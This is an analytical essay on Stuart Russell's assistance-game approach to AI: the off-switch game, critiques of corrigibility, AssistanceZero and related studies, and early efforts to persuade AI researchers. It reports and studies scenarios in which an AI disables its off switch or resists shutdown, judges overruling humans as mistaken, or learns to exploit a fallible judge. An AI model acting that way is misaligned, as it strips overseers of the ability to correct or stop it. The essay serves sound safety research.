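At the start the human observes θ and the robot does not, although both know the probabilities in P₀. At every step they both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions on the basis of what has happened so far. The human's policy can also depend on θ. The best pair of policies achieves

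$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The human teaches and the robot learns because the robot's ignorance reduces the reward they both receive, although the definition doesn't require them to.

In the paper's example, a person wants paperclips and staples, valuing each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can infer only that θ is above one half, so it guesses 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, but a robot that expects to be taught will conclude that she is nearly indifferent and make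 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. A robot that assumed she was doing the best she could alone would misinterpret her choice.

Games in which partners hold private information are generally among the hardest problems that computer scientists study, but in an assistance game the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game can therefore be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible θs, and the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

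POMDPs are still difficult to solve, and in this one the number of actions grew exponentially with the number of reward parameters. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human knows everything relevant to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. They also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In their larger problems, the human still taught and the robot understood the teaching. These problems were still far smaller than those a commercial system faces, and AssistanceZero was a later attempt to narrow this gap.

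### The off-switch game

The most influential result of this programme concerns whether a machine will let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the set-up in the standard form for games of incomplete information, starting with a chance move that sets the action's value.

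Take the action from before, worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and a human who always judges correctly:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth three times as much as acting, because the human stops the robot in exactly the cases where stopping is best. The robot defers because her decision carries information about what it is trying to maximise, so it needs no instinct for obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is a version of the theorem in decision theory that free information cannot lower the expected value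 of a decision.

Suppose the human judges wrongly with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 6(1 − e) to the expected value. A bad action goes ahead with probability e, which contributes −4e. The total is 6 − 10e. Acting yields 2, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and deferring yields 1, which is half the value of acting and the same as switching the robot off at random half the time.

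The paper itself uses a more realistic human, who errs more often when little is at stake. She lets an action of value U go ahead with probability

$$\pi^H(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where β measures how unreliable she is (and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718). If β is 5, she misjudges an action worth ±10 about 12 per cent of the time and one worth ±1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

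$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's permission tracks the action's real value. In the second term, Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The whole term is the value that would be lost if she made those interventions at random.

When the robot is confident and the human is unreliable, the second term outweighs the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this correct in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The same formula also applies to a robot that is confident but wrong.

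In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers cannot solve this problem by making robots as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. On a benchmark that measures only usefulness, the more deferential robot would score lower.

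### Rebuilding the field

A theorem about a robot with three choices falls far short of a new foundation for AI. Russell says that researchers must rebuild search, game playing, constraint satisfaction, planning, reinforcement learning and other areas of AI without assuming a known objective. In each area, they have to decide how to represent the machine's initial uncertainty about what people want and how the machine will learn more about this while it runs.

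In search, for example, a standard algorithm finds the lowest-cost route to a destination, and its designers can prove that it does because they know the cost of every road. Under the new model, the program doesn't know how much this driver dislikes tolls or difficult junctions. It must decide whether the answer would affect the route enough to justify asking, and the old proof doesn't cover that decision. A planner would have to consider side effects that nobody mentioned when stating the goal, and a timetabling program would have to guess which unstated constraints matter. A reinforcement learning program would treat its reward as evidence of what people want rather than as the definition of success. Even a chess program might need to work out whether a child wants a serious opponent or an enjoyable game.

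To infer preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how people actually think, including their limited foresight. Someone who loses at chess has made at least one bad move, and a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. People's behaviour also makes sense only in relation to their larger plans. Someone writing an essay picks the next word in order to finish a paragraph, without comparing it with every other possible use of her afternoon. Russell expects this work to need help from psychology and neuroscience as well as computer science.

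Russell told 80,000 Hours that progress would be slow because the new model has no agreed special cases yet. Researchers under the standard model rarely ask how a machine could optimise objectives in general. They work on narrow cases that everyone recognises, such as learning from reward when the machine can see the full state of its world. By his account, it took more than two thousand years to get from Aristotle's description of goal-directed planning to these cases, by way of probability, utility and, in the twentieth century, rewards that add up over time. Researchers cannot prove theorems about open-ended conversation between a person and a machine, so somebody first has to specify a simple protocol for what each does.

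In Kuhn's terms, Russell offers a new paradigm in the broad sense but not yet an exemplar. Human–robot interaction has come closest to supplying one. Russell said researchers in that field had arrived at similar methods independently. A robot working next to a person has to guess what she is trying to do, even just to keep out of her way.

### A textbook, a centre and a book

Russell is unusually well placed to change what AI students learn, because so many of them use his textbook. Just after finishing its fourth edition, he told 80,000 Hours that the first two chapters now reject the standard model and describe AI as a joint problem for a human and a machine. But the book then acknowledges that all the technical material "is under the old model". The search algorithms still assume a known goal, and the decision problems a known reward. He hoped to fill this gap over the next few years.

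This limits what the revision could achieve. According to Kuhn, students learn a paradigm mainly by working through its model problems. A student who reads two chapters on uncertain objectives and then solves a term's worth of exercises with known objectives has still practised the standard model.

CHAI was founded at Berkeley in 2016 to produce the missing technical work. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $5.6 million over five years to start it, and later grants added more than $12 million. CHAI's faculty came from Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, which gave the programme a presence inside ordinary university departments, as Frickel and Gross would advise. However, its researchers pursue several agendas, and many do not work on assistance games.

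*Human Compatible* and Russell's lectures, including the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, were for a wider audience. The book won warm reviews, although the reviewer for *The Times* found its technical parts too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. Public attention matters to Russell's plan, but he says in his 2022 essay that researchers must agree on designs for provably beneficial AI before policymakers can know what to require. He told his interviewer that there would be no point in compelling companies to follow the three principles while nobody knows how.

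Russell expects commercial incentives to help change the field, because people would pay more for a digital assistant that could learn when they like to hold meetings, and a serious accident caused by one company would hurt the whole industry. He doesn't expect many colleagues to announce that he was right. He suspected that most deep learning researchers did not know his argument, and predicted that within a few years everyone would claim never to have believed in fixed objectives. If he is correct, success will be hard to detect, because researchers could make that claim without having changed their methods.

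### When the machine has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the off-switch result will fail when it is most needed, a problem he calls fully updated deference. An uncertain machine has reason to let us switch it off only while we know something about its true goal that it does not. A capable machine would do better to learn whatever it can from us first. Once we had nothing left to tell it, it would have no reason to defer.

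The off-switch game shows how a robot's incentive to defer to a human disappears. If the robot believes that an action is good with probability p, and the human makes mistakes with probability e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least one half, deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot believes it would be if it acted.

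| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest human error rate at which deferring is still no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

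According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have disagreed about whether this behaviour is a feature or a bug. Those who call it a feature point out that a machine serves someone better by not obeying her if it knows what she wants and knows that she is about to make a mistake. On this view, deference is only a means of serving people well, so the toddler's car is right to keep driving.

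That defence depends on the machine's confidence being justified. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which it isn't, because the programmers made an error in the set of reward functions that the machine considers. If they forgot to include the possibility that an action could be harmful, the machine gives that possibility a probability of zero and can only conclude that a human who reaches for the switch has made a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute for general readers, describes a machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell asks, but only about the colour.

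Russell's book gives a partial answer. The machine must assign some probability, however small, to every logically possible human preference. Evidence could then correct any initial mistake about what people want, but not a mistake about how their behaviour reveals it. For example, a machine that assumes chess players never blunder will become more confident, with every game it watches, that they enjoy losing.

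Later theoretical work shows that the proposal depends on several conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will obey a request to shut down if a set of conditions all hold, including that the agent knows everything the human has observed and that the human never asks for a shutdown she does not need. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a negative result for agents that maximise expected reward given their beliefs. The agent in this proof is uncertain about the state of the world but takes as given a reward function that wrongly assigns positive value to some catastrophes. Shutting down earns nothing, and one available action would permanently replace the agent's rewards with a larger constant. Uncertainty about the world is not enough to make such an agent safe to switch off; it would need the right kind of uncertainty about its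 reward function.

Carey would prefer a machine that obeys a shutdown command as long as one small, verified component works, even if everything else in it is wrong. He admits that the simple ways of building this have their own problems. His criticism seems to me the most damaging because Russell's own argument supports it. If designers cannot write down an objective without leaving something out, they may well leave something out when they write down a range of possible objectives and a theory of human behaviour. Russell can fairly reply that a wide range of objectives is easier to get right than a single one. He has also conceded that the three principles do not guarantee safety. For example, the theory treats the machine's program as separate from the world, but a real machine could persuade someone to rewire it.

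### Whether preferences are the right target

Other critics accept that the machine should be uncertain about its objective but dispute that the objective should be to satisfy human preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences represent human values poorly, because a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it. People also hold values that they cannot measure on one scale, such as loyalty to a friend and honesty towards an employer, so there may be no single utility function for a machine to discover. Expected utility theory also does not determine which preferences deserve to be satisfied. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

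Russell had seen part of the difficulty. *If We Succeed* lists as open problems what to do about the preferences of evil people, how to compare one person's gains with another's losses, and which version of a person to serve when her preferences change over time. A machine might even deliberately change her preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Having more than one person to consider makes the problems worse. A machine that serves only its owner gives an advantage to owners who care little about others, and legal limits on its behaviour would have loopholes. A machine that weighed everyone's interests equally might leave its owner's home to help people in greater need, so few customers would buy it.

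Russell can answer some of this by pointing to his broad definition of preferences, which includes concern for honesty and for other people's welfare. That breadth doesn't help with values that cannot be ranked, because he still defines a person's preferences over gambles between complete futures, and the mathematics only works if she can rank those gambles. Much of the assistance game could survive the change that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. The parameter θ could stand for the right standards for a role, and the machine would still have reason to ask before acting. But the game assumes that the human knows θ, and if the standards have to be negotiated, nobody knows them until the negotiation has taken place.

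### The swing that did not come

In the same 2022 essay, Russell wrote that AI would probably move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one neural network learns the whole path from raw data to output, over the next decade. He expected it to return to systems made of separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to sights and sounds. He noted that this view was far from universal.

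He had six reasons. Deep learning needed too much data and often failed in new situations. Those failures might sink prominent projects such as self-driving cars. Systems that reason with explicit knowledge are easier to analyse, and neural networks are an awkward way to represent general knowledge. Prior knowledge is essential for learning from few examples. Finally, it would be enormously useful to improve a system by telling it something, without collecting more training data. He also thought it too optimistic to expect general-purpose AI from more data and computing power alone, and described language models' understanding as brittle and often parrot-like.

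The decade runs until 2032, but by October 2026 the field relied even more on the large neural networks that Russell expected it to move away from. They are the leading systems for language, images and programming, and companies have improved them with more data, more computing power and new ways of training. One of his reasons now counts in favour of neural networks, because they let people improve a system's answer by giving it information in plain language. However, Waymo, his example of a modular design, has gone on to run driverless taxis in several American cities. Language models also use search engines, calculators and programs that check mathematical proofs, which are explicit systems of the kind he favours. In these combinations, though, the neural network usually does the planning and uses the other program as a tool, whereas Russell expected the reverse.

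His plan for replacing fixed objectives partly depends on this forecast, though his case against them doesn't. An assistance game assumes a program with identifiable parts, including a set of possible rewards, a belief about them and a planner that uses the belief. An engineer can build uncertainty into such a program directly. Deep learning searches through a vast number of programs for one with a low loss, and the resulting program has no identifiable part where an engineer could put a probability distribution over human preferences. Even if the loss rewards helpfulness, training may find a program that scores well for some other reason. Russell told 80,000 Hours that common kinds of reinforcement learning agent contain no representation of their objective. A researcher who wanted to apply his definition to a large language model in 2022 therefore had no method of training the model to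 behave as the definition requires.

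## Making assistance games work at scale

Other researchers had little reason to adopt assistance games while nobody could solve one of realistic size. Solving them is hard because a machine that is uncertain about its reward must do far more computation to choose an action, and because it needs an accurate model of human behavior to learn what people want. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome both obstacles in *AssistanceZero*. Russell was a co-author, and the paper appeared at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

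### Why earlier assistance games stayed small

A robot that doesn't know the goal has to plan for changes in its own beliefs. Before each move, it must consider what the person might do next, what it would learn from that, and how it should then act, repeating this for every step until the end of the task. If the person has ten possible actions at each step, looking five steps ahead means considering 100,000 sequences of human behaviour, before counting the robot's own choices. Malik and colleagues exponentially reduced the computation this planning requires. Even so, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider it too slow for a robot to do while helping someone (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026).

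The robot uses its model of human behaviour to revise its belief about the goal θ. After seeing the person take an action a, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

The human model supplies P(a | θ), the probability that someone who wanted θ would do a. If the model is wrong, the robot's conclusions will be wrong too.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a small example to show how serious this can be. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become shape A or shape B. Shape A needs its next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially believes with probability b that the person wants A. She does want A, and she puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that she builds as though she were alone, it reasons that someone who wanted B would have done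 the same half the time, so its belief in A rises only to 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.3, the new belief is 0.46, and the robot completes shape B. Putting her block on top would also have led to B, so she has no way to get the shape she wants.

A robot that expected her to choose informative moves would do better. If she wanted B, she could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so if she puts it at the side, she must want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning solves the whole game quickly when each goal has an action that singles it out. Most larger tasks lack this property; for example, a person can't show a robot which of millions of houses she wants by placing a single block.

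Earlier studies avoided these difficulties by using small problems. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, most had ten or fewer possible goals and used gridworlds, simulated boards of squares on which a person might want to collect lemons or gemstones. With so few goals, a program can list them all and keep a probability for each.

### Building a house without the blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a much larger problem, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, based on the video game in which players build things from cubic blocks. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant works on the same site but cannot see the blueprint or exchange messages with the builder.

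The site is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. The players can move, place blocks and break blocks, for a total of over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. Both players gain a point when either brings the site one step closer to the blueprint, and lose a point when either takes it one step further away.

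The group took its blueprints from houses that participants in an earlier study had built, and used separate houses for training and testing. Houses are regular enough that an assistant can guess a lot about the goal from a few blocks. It can dig out a foundation knowing very little about the goal, but it needs detailed information to add the decorations. The group's simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft, which makes such experiments feasible for a university laboratory.

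The group first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if high reward tends to follow it. PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the blueprint, but learned to build almost nothing without it.

The likely reason is that most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong. An action with a 40 per cent chance of gaining a point and a 60 per cent chance of losing one scores −0.2 on average, so the assistant does better by doing nothing. To improve, it had to learn to infer the intended house and to act on that inference at the same time, using only a noisy total score that included points the builder won or lost.

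Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results from PPO by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. With all three changes, the assistant built 7 per cent of the house. But they warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may then benefit from preventing the person from placing any blocks.

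### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and explores the promising ones further. The search requires the next state and reward for each move. The rules of chess provide both, but in an assistance game the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant cannot observe.

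AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict what it cannot observe. Given the history of play, the network produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for every position on the site, the probability that the finished house has each type of block there
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

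The search picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a likely human action from the network's predictions, and works out what the site would then look like. It estimates the reward for that step by averaging over the possible goals:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here s is the current site, h is the history so far and h′ is the history after both players have acted. No computer could add up 10^400 terms, but the reward in this game depends on one block at a time, so the program needs only about 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 positions. The goal of writing a persuasive essay would be harder to divide into parts like this.

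During training, the program runs 100 of these simulations for each decision and favours the actions that the search explored most. It then trains the network to predict the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the true blueprint and the builder's next action. The assistant never sees the blueprint while playing, but the training program has it, so the network can learn about the goal at every step, even if the assistant's actions achieved nothing.

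Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with a simulated builder on 1,000 houses that it had not encountered in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with all three changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the builder completed more of the house with 21 per cent fewer actions. PPO did no better when the group also trained it to predict the blueprint, which suggests that prediction helped only when the program used it to plan. AssistanceZero performed just as well when the group turned off the search after training, so the search mattered mainly for training the network.

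### Simulating human builders

An assistant that is good at helping a simulated builder may still be bad at helping people. To find a realistic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, half the time alone and half the time with help from an experienced player. They then compared eight human models, including these three:

| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
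|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, which builds as well as it can | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, which combines imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The near-optimal builder was much too fast and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with such builders did worst when the group paired them with the full range of human models. Imitation predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and the simulated builder fell behind. The group chose piKL, which searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what the recorded people would do.

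However, piKL plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so the simulated builder does not choose blocks to show the assistant its goal, except where the recorded people did so. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example, the human's teaching produced much of the benefit. AssistanceZero solves only the assistant's half of the game, by finding a good response to one fixed pattern of human behaviour.

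### The test with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with a more conventional assistant and an expert human. To make the conventional assistant, they trained a network first to predict a builder's actions and then to imitate an expert helper. The second step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which companies use on language models before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

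Sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice, then once alone, once with the SFT assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an experienced Minecraft player who, like the assistants, could not see the blueprint. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, the average helpfulness ratings were 1.7 for the SFT assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by its ability to learn from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

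This is good evidence that an assistance game with a vast number of goals can produce an assistant that real people find useful, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the usual methods. The SFT assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to imitate, although the group tried 540 combinations of settings to improve it. There was no RLHF assistant, because it is hard for a human judge to say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up.

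The study also did not test the safety properties Russell cares about. Nobody tried to switch the assistant off, and it had little chance to deceive anyone. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant did not face Carey's problem of a machine that has wrongly ruled out what the person wants.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model in an assistance game. The actions would be chat messages, the state would be the conversation so far, and the hidden goal would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. A second language model, perhaps trained further on real conversations, would play the user. A third would read the task description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

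Under this approach, the assistant would learn to act as though it were uncertain, because asking a good question early would raise its final score. Engineers wouldn't need to locate a set of possible rewards inside the network. Deception should also be rewarded less than under RLHF, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from a judge with access to the real task. For programming, the judge could be a set of hidden tests, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed. But the argument depends on the judge being hard to fool, and a language model used as the judge may have blind spots that the assistant learns to exploit during training.

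Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had already built something similar without calling it an assistance game. They gave a simulated user a hidden goal and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for the expected outcome of the whole conversation rather than for its next reply. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, this training increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. The training used standard algorithms, including PPO, which may have worked better than in Minecraft because a language model has already learned a great deal about what people tend to want.

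Assistance games still needed an accurate human model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with different simulated users and tested them on writing tasks with 283 people. The judges knew the user's intent and the assistant didn't, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' outline. When an ordinary language model played the user, the assistant's score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people preferred it to the untrained version only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user had learned from real people's messages to chatbots, the people in the study preferred the trained assistant 58 per cent of the time.

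Suh and colleagues found that models role-playing as users were too cooperative and predictable. Using more capable models for the role did not significantly improve the resulting assistants, but using larger models trained on real messages did. Wu and colleagues had also used a role-playing model and still reported gains with real people. The two studies used different assistants, rewards and simulated users, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

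Other researchers have added planning when the model answers, without changing its training. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define a conversational assistance game and note that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Their program prompts a language model for several weighted guesses about what the user wants. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble.

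Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a user wants one result and a 40 per cent chance that she wants another, and that the right result is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6. If asking her settles the matter but reduces the value by c, asking is worth 1 − c, so the assistant should ask if c is below 0.4. But if she can correct a mistake afterwards with the same reduction, acting first is always better than asking. Its expected value is 1 − 0.4c, because she has to intervene only 40 per cent of the time.

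In a test of preparing meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, the program satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when allowed to reason for longer. Their program looks only one question ahead, and they have yet to test it with real users. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author, had earlier argued that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, so at least one critic of that aim finds the framework useful.

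### Why companies have little reason to switch

None of these studies shows that assistance games would improve a leading commercial assistant. The models that Wu and Suh and their colleagues trained are very small by commercial standards, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses an assistant with only 1.5 billion parameters. Some tests still use the scale that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to move beyond. For example, *MindZero* (2026) trains models to infer people's goals as they act, but tests their assistance in a gridworld where the goal is to join two coloured blocks.

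This line of research is also small. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an undated page in a review of AI safety research, lists five papers, and two of them try to help people without inferring a reward. In one of the two, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about changes she might want. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the original assistance game and AssistanceZero papers, is also a co-author of this one, so even a founder of the approach is exploring ways to avoid its hardest step, inferring the reward.

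A company would need evidence that an assistance game produces a better product than its current training, and by enough to justify simulating and judging whole conversations. The Minecraft study cannot provide that evidence because it lacks a comparison against full RLHF. Companies do have an advantage over universities, because their records of real conversations could make simulated users much more realistic.

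But a company could use those records without accepting Russell's view of what AI should be. It could train an assistant to ask better questions by rewarding good questions directly, as in *SpeakRL* (2025), or by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). Both methods fit into the reinforcement learning that companies already use. An assistant trained this way might ask before acting in ordinary conversations, but the off-switch theorem would not guarantee that it would let anyone shut it down.

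## Persuading established researchers, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 nobody had written down an assistance game, and even in 2025 companies had little reason to adopt one. People who worried about advanced AI could still try to persuade researchers by argument. Since 2015 they have held private conferences, published open letters, interviewed researchers individually and tested which essays researchers liked. Surveys from the same period record how researchers' opinions changed, but they provide much less evidence about whether their work changed.

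### The Puerto Rico letter and the first grants

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute was a charity founded the year before to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. According to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in a session on whether machines might rapidly make themselves more intelligent. The organisers kept journalists out, barred anyone from sharing a participant's remarks without permission, and set aside more than two hours on each full day for discussions on the beach. The conference gave them the kind of sustained contact with possible recruits that Frickel and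 Gross recommend.

The institute circulated a four-paragraph open letter at the conference and published it later that month. The signatories called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". A twelve-page list of research priorities accompanied the letter and divided the work into four parts: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against attack, and control (if I built it wrong, can I fix it?).

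More than 150 people signed the letter at first, including heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, had looked for common ground between people who feared extinction and people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning the field. So signing did not commit anyone to a view about how large the danger was, or to doing anything about it.

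The institute went further when it invited grant proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) quotes its claim that the field had until then "focused on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". The institute wrote that AI systems must do what we want them to do. This is close to Russell's position.

Elon Musk paid for most of the grants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports his statement that he was committing $10 million because leading AI researchers had said that safety was important and he agreed with them, so the letter's clearest effect was on a donor. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 per project. Three of the projects were about learning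 what people prefer by observing their behaviour. In another, Tom Dietterich, president of a leading professional association for AI, studied how a learning system could notice that it was in a situation its designers had not anticipated. Others dealt with autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the total because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could fund. It regarded the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it was pleased with the quality. It also thought the terms had put some academics off. The institute capped overheads at 15 per cent and told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy had not been able to ask them why, but their withdrawal may help to explain why deep learning, the approach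 that was taking over the field, was under-represented among the winners.

### Principles that almost everyone could accept

The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, this time to produce a set of shared principles. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, describes a two-day workshop at which grant recipients presented their progress, followed by a longer conference.

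The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at the Asilomar AI Principles. They condensed proposals from earlier reports into a draft list, surveyed the participants and revised the list before the meeting. Small groups then rewrote it, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and the organisers polled everybody on each version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. The principles were signed by 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people. The signatories included the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Russell and Yudkowsky.

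Some of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's published list were demanding if taken literally. One called for highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values", which nobody knew how to build. Another would subject self-improving systems to "strict safety and control measures". But the principles set no deadlines and specified no methods, so a researcher could sign all 23 without changing their research. A rule that discards any principle opposed by more than a tenth of participants tends to produce principles of this kind.

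Signatories who agreed on the wording still disagreed about which issues mattered most. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against making strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that concern a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Bengio chose to comment on the principle about shared prosperity, and argued that a more equal society would be less likely to misuse AI.

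### Why deep learning researchers discounted Russell

Russell had started to speak publicly about the danger in 2013. Status in machine learning depends on the approach a person is associated with, so his standing in the field made him less persuasive than it should have. A researcher who shared Russell's fears, and who entered the field during the deep learning boom, later recalled that colleagues dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher. The term is short for "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning replaced. The label was unfair, because Russell had helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning, but it had some basis, because he expected the field to return to systems based on logic and probability.

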